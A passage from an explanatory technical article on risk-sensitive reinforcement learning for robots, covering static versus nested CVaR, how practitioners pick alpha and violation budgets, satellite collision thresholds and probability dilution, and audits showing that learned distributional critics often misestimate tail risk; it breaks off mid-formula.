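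Mestres and colleagues measured the fraction of simulated episodes with at least one violation, over five training runs. For the walking humanoid, a violation meant dropping too low, leaning too far or losing balance as judged by the pressure under the feet. With their method, the humanoid learned to walk with substantially fewer violations than with an unconstrained algorithm, and eventually earned a similar reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within set height limits. In the squatting task, the unconstrained algorithm did about as well once it included a suitable penalty for unsafe behaviour, though the right penalty depended heavily on the task. The drone's violation rate stayed low throughout training.

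The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. These demonstrations did not count failures over a known amount of operation.

The paper states that its experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including those on the number of sampled episodes and the size of the training steps. It also calls the probabilistic guarantees loose compared with the safety achieved in practice. Even if the budgets held exactly, they would allow 36 violations per hour of ten-second episodes for the humanoid and 18 for the drone. A violation for the drone means coming within ten centimetres of an obstacle or the arena's edge, so it is not necessarily a collision.

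### One alpha per episode or one at every step

CVaR also depends on the unit to which alpha applies. *Static* CVaR uses one alpha for the total cost of an episode, as the earlier examples did. Mead and colleagues chose it because it makes a level of risk aversion easier to interpret. *Nested* CVaR, also called dynamic or iterated CVaR, applies alpha at every step to the cost of that step plus the CVaR of what follows:

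CVaR(C₀ + CVaR(C₁ + CVaR(C₂ + …)))

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives this formula in terms of discounted rewards.

The main argument for nesting is consistency over time. Under static CVaR, the plan that looks best at the start may not look best halfway through if the robot applies the same alpha again. To stick to the original plan, the robot has to adjust alpha according to the outcomes so far. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), alpha moves from 0.1 to 1.0 after a single transition. A nested objective needs no such adjustment, and the best action depends only on the present state. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), nesting also keeps an agent out of catastrophic states, whereas static CVaR favours actions that perform better in general.

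The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds across steps. Suppose each of two steps brings a loss of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and alpha is 0.5. In the worst half of episodes, the total loss is 4 or 2 equally often, so static CVaR is 3. Nested CVaR uses the worse outcome at both steps and gives 4, although only a quarter of episodes lose that much. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes nested risk as potentially much more conservative for this reason, and harder to interpret. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, an agent with a nested alpha of 0.1 accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

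Each nested step can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by up to 1/α. Over 50 steps, even a mild alpha of 0.9 can narrow the objective to the worst 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of outcomes. Over the hospital robot's 3,600 steps, the lower limit on this fraction is so small that the objective can amount to planning for the worst case. Doubling the number of decisions per second would square that limit, even with alpha unchanged.

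Nested CVaR does not always reach that limit. If a single impact is the only cost and is equally likely at every step, there are no earlier losses for later ones to add to. In that case, nested CVaR for the hospital robot with alpha at 0.05 is 0.0198, almost the same as the static 0.02.

Nested CVaR can even be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a delivery goes through one of two corridors with equal probability. The first has a cost of 10 for a quarter of the deliveries that use it and 0 for the rest, and the second always has a cost of 4. With alpha at 0.5, nested CVaR is 5 and static CVaR is 5.5. Mead and colleagues likewise warn that nested CVaR can make behaviour too optimistic as well as too conservative. An engineer therefore can't convert a nested alpha into a static one, let alone into failures per hour, from the number of steps alone.

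## How practitioners choose risk levels and budgets

After engineers fix the unit in which a risk level or budget applies, they must choose its value. Most set alpha by convention or try several values and keep the one that performs best, within limits imposed by the training batch size. None of these methods involves deciding how many injuries would be acceptable. That decision arises only when someone first states a permitted probability of failure and then adjusts the design to meet it, as spacecraft operators do.

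### Levels borrowed from finance

Alphas of 0.05 and 0.01 were already standard in banking when reinforcement learning researchers adopted CVaR. In 1994 J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, a method for measuring market risk that used a one-day 95% VaR. Two years later the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, adopted a 99% VaR over ten days. Its current market-risk standard, issued in 2016 and revised in 2019, instead uses a 97.5% expected shortfall, which is CVaR with an alpha of 0.025.

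For a normal distribution, the two Basel measures are nearly equal. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean loss, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 above it. For the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with index 2, expected shortfall is about 26% higher than the old 99% VaR, so a bank exposed to rare, very large losses has to hold more capital.

These levels make sense for a bank because it holds capital to absorb the losses, whereas a hospital has no reserve that could absorb an injury. They also make sense because supervisors check the bank's VaR estimates against its actual losses. In 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 99% daily VaR two or three times, and under the Basel rules five or more exceedances can raise the bank's capital requirement.

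### Sweeping alpha for the best performance

Many researchers train or test with several alphas and keep the best. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepted only small pegs, and the researchers did not give the arm the exact size of its peg or how far each command would move it. The training algorithm sampled combinations of these unknowns, predicted the return under each, and improved the policy on the worst fraction alpha of them. The researchers tried alphas of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 0.5 worked best. They warn that too low an alpha makes the policy overly conservative and harms its performance. They also considered the amount of computation, which in their method falls as alpha falls.

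The best value can change with the conditions of the test. Patel, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information*, simulated a spacecraft that chooses a landing site while rocks and slopes come into view only near the ground. The lander gives each site a score:

score = expected value − m × (standard deviation of what is still unknown)

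The multiplier m depends only on alpha, and is 1.27 at an alpha of 0.25 and 0.35 at 0.80. In the hardest setting, the standard deviation starts at 5 points, on a map whose initial values range from −10 to 10. A site the lander has learned nothing about therefore loses 6.4 points at an alpha of 0.25 and 1.8 points at 0.80.

Patel and colleagues swept alpha under two schedules for how late the hidden detail appears. At a tenth of the altitude where the sensor first adds information, it has revealed about half of that detail under the first schedule and 22% under the second. Alphas that were nearly the best for poor landings under the first schedule were not under the second. From this sweep they chose 0.80 for a planner that heads for the highest-scoring site and 0.25 for one that also tries to gather information. They call the dependence on conditions a practical limitation of a fixed alpha.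 They also describe the standard deviation as a designed stand-in for missing information, so an alpha of 0.25 doesn't correspond to the worst quarter of any real set of landings.

When engineers choose alpha by testing several values, the choice also depends on which outcome they measure. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) studied planners for robots that cannot observe their own situation exactly. Each planner keeps 200 weighted guesses about the current state. The risk-averse versions judge an action by its average cost over the worst tenth of those guesses, which is CVaR with alpha at 0.1. In a simulated task where a robot pushes an object past an obstacle, this change cut one planner's average collisions per episode from 2.83 to 1.78, but it also cut the share of episodes that reached the goal from 68% to 27%. With another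 planner, average collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66 and the share of episodes that reached the goal fell from 64% to 33%.

If the robot repeats the task until the object reaches the goal, the average number of collisions per completed push is the number of collisions per episode divided by the success rate. With the risk-averse cost, this average rises from 4.2 to 6.6 for the first planner and from 4.4 to 5.0 for the second. The alpha that gives fewer collisions per episode therefore gives more per completed push. Pariente and Indelman attribute the low completion rate to the user's choice of alpha and say that intermediate values trade collisions against completed pushes. Even after a sweep over alpha, someone has to decide how many collisions a completed push is worth.

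### How many bad episodes a batch contains

The size of a training batch sets a practical lower limit on alpha, because the standard CVaR method learns from only α × N of the N episodes in a batch. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the usual range for alpha. With its batches of 400 episodes, an alpha of 0.05 selects 20 and an alpha of 0.01 selects 4. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) updated its policies after every 20 episodes, so its alphas of 0.1 and 0.2 selected 2 and 4.

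An estimate from so few episodes is noisy. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) proves an upper bound on the error of an estimated CVaR gradient, the direction in which to adjust the decision. With n samples, the bound is proportional to 1/(alpha × √n). If alpha falls from 0.05 to 0.01, keeping the bound the same requires 25 times as many samples.

Lowering alpha alone cannot focus training on rare failures. The hospital robot, for example, fails in one delivery in a thousand, so about two thirds of its batches of 400 deliveries would contain no failures. In such a batch, an alpha of 0.05 would select the 20 worst deliveries, which would be slow but not failures. A batch would need 20,000 deliveries to contain 20 failures on average. Lowering alpha to 0.001, the failure rate, would select less than one delivery from a batch of 400.

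A small alpha can also stop training. Greenberg and colleagues used another version of the hidden-guard maze, in which the guard appears in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average. Early in training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal, and all of these had the same low return of −32. The standard method weights each tail episode by how far its return falls below the VaR. When all the tail returns are equal, every weight is zero and the policy stops changing. At times the agent took the long, safe route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never used them. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*.

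Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first starts training with alpha at 1 and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training, so that the agent learns from successful episodes early on. The second makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the training data and corrects for this by weighting each episode by a likelihood ratio, the probability of its conditions in the original distribution divided by their probability in the altered one. In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when both parts were used. With only the falling alpha, it learned the risky short route, and with only the altered conditions, it still ignored successful episodes.

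In a simulated driving task with alpha set to 0.01, the car ahead took 20 actions per episode and braked hard with probability 0.002 at each, so about 4% of episodes included hard braking. CeSoR made such events more common in training and reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse on CVaR than an algorithm that optimised only the mean.

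CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but mostly not in a real setting such as a hospital corridor. It also limits the likelihood ratios to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If the sampler made a condition ten times as common, its correct weight would be 1/10, but the limit would raise that to 1/5. Training would then treat the condition as twice as common as it really is, and the tail used in training would no longer match the nominal alpha exactly.

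Mead and colleagues' Return Capping method needs no control over conditions. It keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap, then maximises the mean. Improving an episode already above the cap doesn't raise this mean, so training focuses on episodes below the cap. Mead and colleagues prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, maximising the mean capped return also gives the best CVaR policy. Because that VaR is unknown in advance, the algorithm moves the cap towards the current policy's VaR after each update, while keeping it at or above a chosen minimum.

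In one version of the guarded maze, all six Return Capping runs found the long route. A comparison method that discarded the better episodes found it in two of six runs, and three of its runs never learned to reach the goal. But the minimum cap strongly affected Return Capping's results in the mazes. Luo and Delage, using their smaller batches in a similar maze, found that Return Capping did not settle on the long route in every run, while their own method did. Their method adds a second term to the objective, the average of the VaRs at levels below alpha, which the algorithm can learn from every episode. They leave open whether their method always converges.

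### The values in use

The alphas in these experiments range from 0.01 to 0.80, but they are fractions of different things:

| Work | Alpha | What it is a fraction of | How the value was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues | 0.05 (maze), 0.01 (driving) | Episodes | Fixed for each task |
| Mead and colleagues | 0.05 or 0.2 | Episodes | Fixed for each task |
| Luo and Delage | 0.1 or 0.2 | Episodes | Fixed for each task |
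| Pariente and Indelman | 0.1 | The robot's guesses about its current state | Same for all tasks |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.5 | Possible environments | Best of four values |
| Patel and colleagues | 0.25 or 0.80 | An assumed normal distribution of a site's value | Best in a sweep |

An alpha of 0.1 over episodes refers to the worst tenth of runs. An alpha of 0.1 over the robot's guesses about its state applies at every step, including in runs that end well, and has no effect when the robot is certain. Copying a value from one row to another would therefore change its meaning, even if both authors used the same formula.

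### Changing alpha while the robot works

Engineers can train a policy for many values of alpha and choose one after training. Worst Cases Policy Gradients, a method by Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, trains one policy that takes alpha as an extra input. The method samples alpha at random between 0 and 1 during training, so an operator can adjust it afterwards without retraining.

Xie and colleagues included this method in their peg-insertion test. Its worst return averaged 33.8 at the best of four settings, compared with 83.4 for their own method. When they also gave the policy the expected range of conditions, the average rose from 33.8 to 68.3. In that task, information about the conditions improved the worst case more than any of the four settings did.

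Zeng and Dixit used an algorithm to choose alpha for their four-legged robot. They trained separate policies at several levels and loaded three onto the robot: one with alpha at 0.05, one with 0.25, and one that maximised only the mean return. A *multi-armed bandit*, an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward, then chose among them. It computed each policy's average reward so far, added a bonus for policies it had tried less often, and ran the one with the highest total.

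Within about two minutes, the bandit settled on the mean-return policy on flat ground and on the 0.25 policy on a ramp. On the ramp that policy also had the highest success rate, 70%. On artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath, the results were less reassuring:

| Policy | Trials completed without a fall | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 |
| Alpha 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 |
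| Mean return only | 55% | 1.09 |

The bandit ruled out the 0.05 policy, which fell least often, and split its choices between the other two. Each trial on grass lasted up to 80 seconds. In an hour of such trials, a failure rate of 15% means about 7 failures, and rates of 40% to 45% mean 18 to 20. These percentages are rough, since they come from 15 trials per policy and most do not correspond to a whole number of trials. The bandit rejected the cautious policy because it maximised the same reward as training, which mainly measured how well the robot followed speed commands, and the cautious policy followed them less well. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit does not account for the risk of failure or favour safer policies with lower rewards.

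A bandit that counted failures instead would learn slowly, and people would be injured while it learned. To distinguish between two hospital policies under which someone is hit in 0.1% and 0.2% of deliveries, it would need on the order of ten thousand deliveries with each, and about thirty people would be hit.

Wang and colleagues analyse learning with an alpha that changes over time, for example when a robot enters uncertain terrain. Their theorem bounds how far the learner falls behind the best decision at each moment, and the bound grows with the cumulative change in alpha. The algorithm takes the sequence of alphas as an input, so the engineer still has to supply it.

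### Tuning until a validation test passes

Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, start from a permitted probability of violation and let an algorithm find the setting that achieves it. They call this probability alpha, but it is a violation budget, δ. Their method controls a system whose equations have unknown parameters and whose internal state nobody can measure directly. It works as follows:

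1. The engineer states a constraint, a planning horizon and a budget δ for violations over the whole horizon.
2. A sampling algorithm combines prior knowledge with recorded data and draws many plausible versions of the system. Each version, called a scenario, has its own parameters, current state and future disturbances.
3. An optimiser looks for control inputs that minimise the operating cost plus a weight multiplied by the CVaR of the constraint function, which is positive when the constraint fails.
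4. A validation procedure applies those inputs to separate scenarios and counts the violations.
5. If the count is low enough to certify the budget, the procedure accepts the inputs. Otherwise it adjusts the weight and returns to step 3.

The weight on CVaR has no meaning outside this loop, since a weight of 10 might be strict for one system and lax for another. The engineer never has to interpret it, because the count of violations connects the design to the budget.

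Checking a controller against a small violation budget takes many validation scenarios. If none of them violates the constraint, a standard calculation requires 59 scenarios to show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.05. For a budget of 0.001, it requires 2,995. Any procedure that tries again after a failed test must also account for the extra attempts. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad controller, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

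The certificate covers only scenarios that are plausible under the model. Lefringhausen and colleagues assume that the real system belongs to a known family of equations and that its parameters come from the stated prior distribution. If either assumption is wrong, the validation scenarios contain the same error as the design scenarios. The guarantee also covers only one planning horizon, so each time the controller replans with new measurements, a separate guarantee applies. If a delivery robot replanned once a second with a risk budget of 0.001 per cycle, the union bound on the probability of any failure during a six-minute delivery would be 0.36, although the true probability could be much lower because the horizons overlap.

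Lefringhausen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a vertical farm, where a violation need not hurt anyone. The loop can enforce a budget of 0.1 as readily as a smaller one if enough scenarios are available and some set of inputs can meet the budget. The person who enters δ has to judge how much harm is acceptable, and may derive δ from a safety target.

### Budgets set by spacecraft operators

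In space missions, the operator usually chooses the risk level. Patel and colleagues note that for crewed spacecraft, the probability of losing the crew often determines whether a mission is acceptable. This probability measures harm directly and is easy to interpret.

Ono, Pavone, Kuwata and Balaram (2015), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, plan landings on Mars and the Moon under such a limit. As in the Bayesian method, the operator sets only the maximum probability of failure, here for the whole descent, and the algorithm finds the penalty for failure. It adds a trial penalty to the mission objective it minimizes, computes the best policy, and raises or lowers the penalty until the policy meets the limit. By repeating the calculation with several limits, the operator can see how much mission performance would be lost with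 each reduction in risk.

Satellite operators set a limit on the probability of collision for each close approach to another object. NASA recommends a manoeuvre when the computed probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, and many other operators use a similar threshold. SpaceX reported in 2024 that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre at 1 in a million. The size of the fleet helps to explain the difference. If a constellation had 100,000 close approaches a year, each just below its threshold, it could expect up to ten collisions a year with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and up to one every ten years with a threshold of 1 in a million. A stricter threshold uses more fuel and interrupts service more often, so each operator has to judge how much of both to give up to prevent a collision.

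### How poor tracking lowers the computed risk

Even a budget that someone has set with harm in mind can fail if the computed probability is misleading. Suppose two satellites have a combined radius R, the predicted distance between them at closest approach is d, and the tracking error has standard deviation σ in both directions that matter. If R is small compared with σ, the computed probability of collision is approximately

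P ≈ R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

With R at 10 metres and d at 200 metres, the results are:

| Tracking error σ | Computed probability | Manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.0000067 | No |
| 141 m | 0.00092 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.000049 | No |

With good tracking, the operator has reason to believe the satellites will miss. As tracking gets worse, the calculated probability of a collision first rises, because a collision becomes harder to rule out. It then falls, because the calculation spreads the probability over such a large area that little of it falls in the small region where the satellites would collide. In the last row, poor data make the probability low enough that the operator can skip the manoeuvre. This effect is called *probability dilution*. With σ above 707 metres, even a predicted direct hit gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, so no prediction could trigger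 a manoeuvre.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the fault lies in using a probability distribution to represent inferences about a fixed but unknown path. They prove that any such method will assign high confidence to some false statements almost regardless of the data. When tracking is poor, "these satellites will not collide" is one such statement. They recommend drawing a region around the predicted positions that is large enough to contain the true positions with a chosen frequency, and manoeuvring whenever the region includes a collision. This caps the chance of missing a real collision at a level the operator chooses.

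When tracking is poor, the cap requires the operator to react to many objects. To miss at most 1 in 10,000 real collisions with a σ of 1,000 metres, the operator would have to react to every object with a predicted miss distance below about 4.3 kilometres. This gives the operator a reason to improve the tracking, whereas the ordinary threshold rewards leaving it poor.

A ground robot that estimates where people are can face the same problem, depending on its risk budget. If the robot and a person have a combined radius of half a metre, a budget of 0.05 per encounter could let the robot drive straight at the person's estimated position once the error in that estimate exceeded about 1.6 metres. With a budget of 0.001, the error would have to exceed 11 metres.

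## Whether a learned critic measures the tail that alpha refers to

When a robot estimates its risk with a learned critic, alpha applies to the critic's predictions. An alpha of 0.05 then picks out the worst 5% of predicted outcomes, which can differ from the worst 5% of actual outcomes even if the hospital's corridors match the training simulator exactly.

### How a critic learns the tail

Most critics learn by *bootstrapping*, without waiting for an episode to end. After each step, training compares the critic's prediction for the current state with a target, which is the cost just observed plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. In quantile temporal-difference learning, a widely used version, the critic holds m estimates for each state, at the levels 1/(2m), 3/(2m) and so on up to 1 − 1/(2m). An estimate at level 0.9 should have 90% of the targets below it. Training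 raises the estimate if fewer targets lie below it and lowers the estimate if more do.

The number of quantiles limits which failures the critic can represent. With 32 quantiles, as in Ovinnikov and colleagues' critic, the highest level is 0.984. The hospital robot hits someone in 0.1% of deliveries, so at the start of a delivery the cost at that level is 0. Even if the critic had learned every quantile perfectly, it would give a CVaR of 0 at an alpha of 0.05, where the true value is 0.02. It would need more than 500 quantiles for any of them to include the impact. With 501, one of the 25 or so quantiles in the tail would equal 1, giving a CVaR of about 0.04, twice the true value. The same critic can be more accurate just before a collision, when the probability of impact is high.

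Bootstrapping adds a second error, because each prediction is learned from the next one, including its mistakes. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that the method converges, but to a distribution that generally differs from the true one. In their example, an agent moves between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A return of 20 would require staying in the first state forever, which has probability zero. But a critic with two quantiles puts half the probability on 20, because the target for its upper quantile is computed from that same quantile. That estimate raises the others, so a robot that measured risk from the low end of the returns would underestimate it. With 100 quantiles, one is still at 20, but the overall fit is close.

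Rowland and colleagues also bound the average gap between the learned and true quantiles:

average gap ≤ (largest return − smallest return) / (2m × (1 − γ))

With a cost between 0 and 1 at each step and γ at 0.99, total discounted costs range from 0 to 100. The bound is then 156 for 32 quantiles, which exceeds the whole range, and 25 for 200 quantiles. Actual errors can be far smaller, especially when there is little randomness. But if the gap lies entirely in the tail, the error in CVaR is 1/α times the average gap, or 20 times at an alpha of 0.05. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) adds that heavier-tailed rewards can slow the improvement from using more quantiles.

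Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove how fast the estimates approach the distribution they settle on. With m quantiles, the error after T updates of every state shrinks roughly as √(m/T), so doubling m takes about twice as many updates for the same accuracy. The proof assumes a fixed policy, a separate table entry for each state, and rewards with a smooth, continuous distribution. However, a collision cost of 0 or 1 is discrete, and a robot's critic is usually a neural network that learns while the policy changes.

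### Small alphas and selected errors

A smaller alpha can also magnify a critic's errors. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove that the error in CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √α. If that quantile error is one unit of cost, the CVaR can be wrong by up to 4.5 units at an alpha of 0.05 and up to 10 at 0.01.

Their algorithm still uses the critic's CVaR to improve the policy, but it sets the weight of the safety penalty from the costs of recent episodes, so an underestimate by the critic can't keep the penalty low while actual costs are high. Even so, in a simulated driving test with a cost limit of 0.1, every algorithm they compared, including their own, settled above the limit. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

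Training also tends to select actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true tail cost of 0.02, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimates are correct on average, but if a robot picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.005, a quarter of the true tail cost.

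*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* measures this kind of bias on simulated navigation tasks by comparing the critic's predictions with recorded costs. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the policies exceeded the cost limit. The bias of the paper's own method later approached zero, while the other methods became too cautious or remained unstable. According to the paper, when costs are rare, underestimating them is a bigger obstacle than the way the robot explores.

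### Taking the best CVaR at every step

Even a critic that estimates the tail perfectly can lead to the wrong policy. Many algorithms pick, in each state, the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the episode. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) use two small decision problems to prove that this rule need not optimise either static or nested CVaR.

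Let alpha be 0.2. In the first problem, an episode ends at once with a return of 1 with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a certain 0.05 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes all return 0, so the rule takes the certain 0.05, and the worst fifth of episodes averages 0.05. This does not maximize static CVaR, because if the agent gambled instead, only 9% of episodes would return 0 and the worst fifth would average 0.55.

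In the second problem, the agent chooses at the start between a guaranteed return of 0.05 and a path that returns 0 if two unlucky events both occur, each with probability 0.3, and 1 otherwise. The path has a CVaR of 0.55, so an agent following the rule takes it. Nested CVaR applies alpha to each event in turn and gives the path a value of 0, so under that measure the guaranteed 0.05 is better. The rule fails in both problems because it uses the whole remaining return, as in static CVaR, but applies alpha afresh in every state, as in nested CVaR.

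In Lim and Malik's remedy, the agent starts with the VaR of its return as a threshold, then subtracts each reward as it arrives and corrects for discounting. It picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the remaining threshold. In the Atari game Asterix, with alpha at 0.25, the usual rule did worse on both mean return and CVaR than an agent that ignored risk, while the new rule gave a better CVaR overall.

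Lim and Malik leave open whether the remedy always converges, and *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in the critic affect the threshold too. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) applies the original criticism to algorithms from five papers published between 2018 and 2024. An engineer who sets alpha to 0.05 in one of these algorithms can't assume that training optimises the worst 5% of episodes, even with a perfect critic.

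### An audit of learned risk in games

Checking a critic's tail directly requires many futures from the same state. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, obtained them by saving and restarting a simulator. The audit covered 33 training runs of three standard algorithms on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. QR-DQN learns a fixed set of quantiles, C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed set of returns, and IQN can estimate the quantile at any level.

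Prasad first looked for states in which the critic predicted a risk trade-off between its two highest-valued actions. Prasad measured this trade-off as the average distance between the actions' quantiles minus the difference between their means. The result is zero when one action is at least as good at every quantile, and positive when each action is better at some quantiles. A preference for caution can change the choice only when the result is positive.

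From each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by the size of the claimed trade-off, and tested 49 from different parts of the ranking. For each of the two actions, Prasad ran the simulator 2,000 times from the saved state with fresh random numbers, taking that action first and then following the agent's policy. Prasad counted a claim as refuted if the claimed trade-off was larger than the simulated returns could plausibly support, at 95% confidence, and as confirmed if the simulated trade-off was larger than sampling noise alone would produce.

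Two earlier versions of the audit had gone wrong. In one, the saved copies included the random number generator's state, so every restart produced the same outcome and all risk looked false. In the other, the results from 200 restarts per action were so noisy that a fixed threshold appeared to confirm two thirds of the claims. Engineers who test a robot's critic in simulation could make either mistake.

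The table gives the share of claims that the final audit refuted among the top 2% of each ranking:

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correction for the number of tests, the audit confirmed none of the predicted trade-offs in 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and simulated trade-offs was between −0.11 and 0.08. In a fifth of QR-DQN's highest-ranked Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball permanently and all 2,000 simulated futures gave the same return, yet the critic predicted a trade-off.

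Part of the high refutation rate comes from the test itself, because large claims are easier to refute than small ones. To check for this effect, Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's claims among the tested states. The audit refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled claims and 79% of the strongest original claims, so the critics' strongest claims fit their states no better than randomly assigned ones.

Prasad then asked whether the critics' CVaR at an alpha of 0.1 at least pointed to the safer action. This test used highly ranked states where the simulated CVaRs clearly differed. Such a difference doesn't require a trade-off, because one action can be better throughout. For QR-DQN, the results were:

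| Game | States | Safer action chosen by the critic's CVaR | Safer action chosen by the critic's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

The CVaR advice was useful in Breakout, worse than a coin toss in Seaquest and about as good as one in Asterix. In Seaquest, following it lost about twice as much CVaR as following the mean. C51's CVaR did worse than its mean in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether the advice would help.

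The audit detected real risk when it was present. In a ten-step corridor built as a control, the agent repeatedly chose between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin toss with the same mean. The size of each gamble varied and was visible to the agent. The audit confirmed 97% of the claims there, and the critic's CVaR favoured the safer action at least 99% of the time. In a version with much smaller gambles, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs. The network can therefore represent risk in at least some settings, but the corridor's risks are immediate and visible, while those in the games arise through long chains of events.

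Prasad attributes the false risk predictions to the training process, including bootstrapping from a policy that keeps changing. When the same algorithm was retrained from a different random start, the new critic typically reproduced only 3.8% of the size of a top prediction. The predicted spread therefore reflects accidents of training as well as chance in the game. Prasad links this to a 2019 argument by Clements and colleagues that a quantile critic's spread mixes chance with epistemic uncertainty. Some critics deliberately include that uncertainty in the risk, but here the spread did not identify the states where risk was real, so ranking the states put the largest errors at the top.

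None of the three repairs that Prasad tried produced usable claims. Training QR-DQN to maximise CVaR at an alpha of 0.25 left 88–98% of its top claims refuted. Averaging five critics lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 57% in Asterix but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. It produced only eight confirmed claims, all in Breakout. Rescaling the claims to fit simulated outcomes reduced refutations only by shrinking the strongest claims until no trade-off remained.

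Prasad states that these experiments did not involve robots. A physical robot can't return to the same state thousands of times. The experiments also concern differences in game score between two actions, so the 40–95% is not an error rate for predicted collisions. The same algorithms did better on a small risk task in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where C51 and IQN found the policy with the best CVaR at an alpha of 0.1 in all six runs, although neither had an exact tail. A critic can choose well if it ranks the available actions correctly, but a failure rate calculated from its predictions is right only if the tail itself is right.

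### A risk threshold on a robot arm

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested a risk critic on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. SQRL, one of the methods they compared, trains a critic to predict the risk of breaking a constraint. If the predicted risk after a proposed action reached a threshold, a cautious policy took over. Each version ran 50 times:

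| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a red block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

When the SQRL threshold was halved, there were three fewer violations in 50 runs, which could easily be due to chance, and 33 more lifts were left unfinished. Violations per safe lift rose from 0.4 to 2.75.

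The 28% doesn't by itself prove that the critic was wrong, because the threshold and the result measure different things. The threshold of 0.1 applied at each step to a discounted risk, calculated as if the cautious policy would act from then on. The 28% is a share of whole runs, in which the task policy and the cautious one took turns. Even with an exact critic, an arm that repeatedly accepted risks just under 0.1 could accumulate a much larger total risk, so the engineer has to count failures to learn the failure rate at a given threshold.

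### Calibration on held-out outcomes

Critics can still be useful if engineers check the resulting decisions against outcomes not used in training. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, use such a check to obtain a guarantee on CVaR. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to guarantee properties of a model's output without assuming the model is correct.

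The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the minimum of an expression over a number c. Any fixed c therefore gives a value at least as large as the true CVaR. The engineer lists K candidate values of c. For each one, the model chooses the actions that it predicts will have the smallest average loss beyond c. The engineer then applies those actions to n held-out cases, records the actual losses L, and calculates

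c + average of max(0, L − c)/α + B × √(ln(K/η)/(2n))

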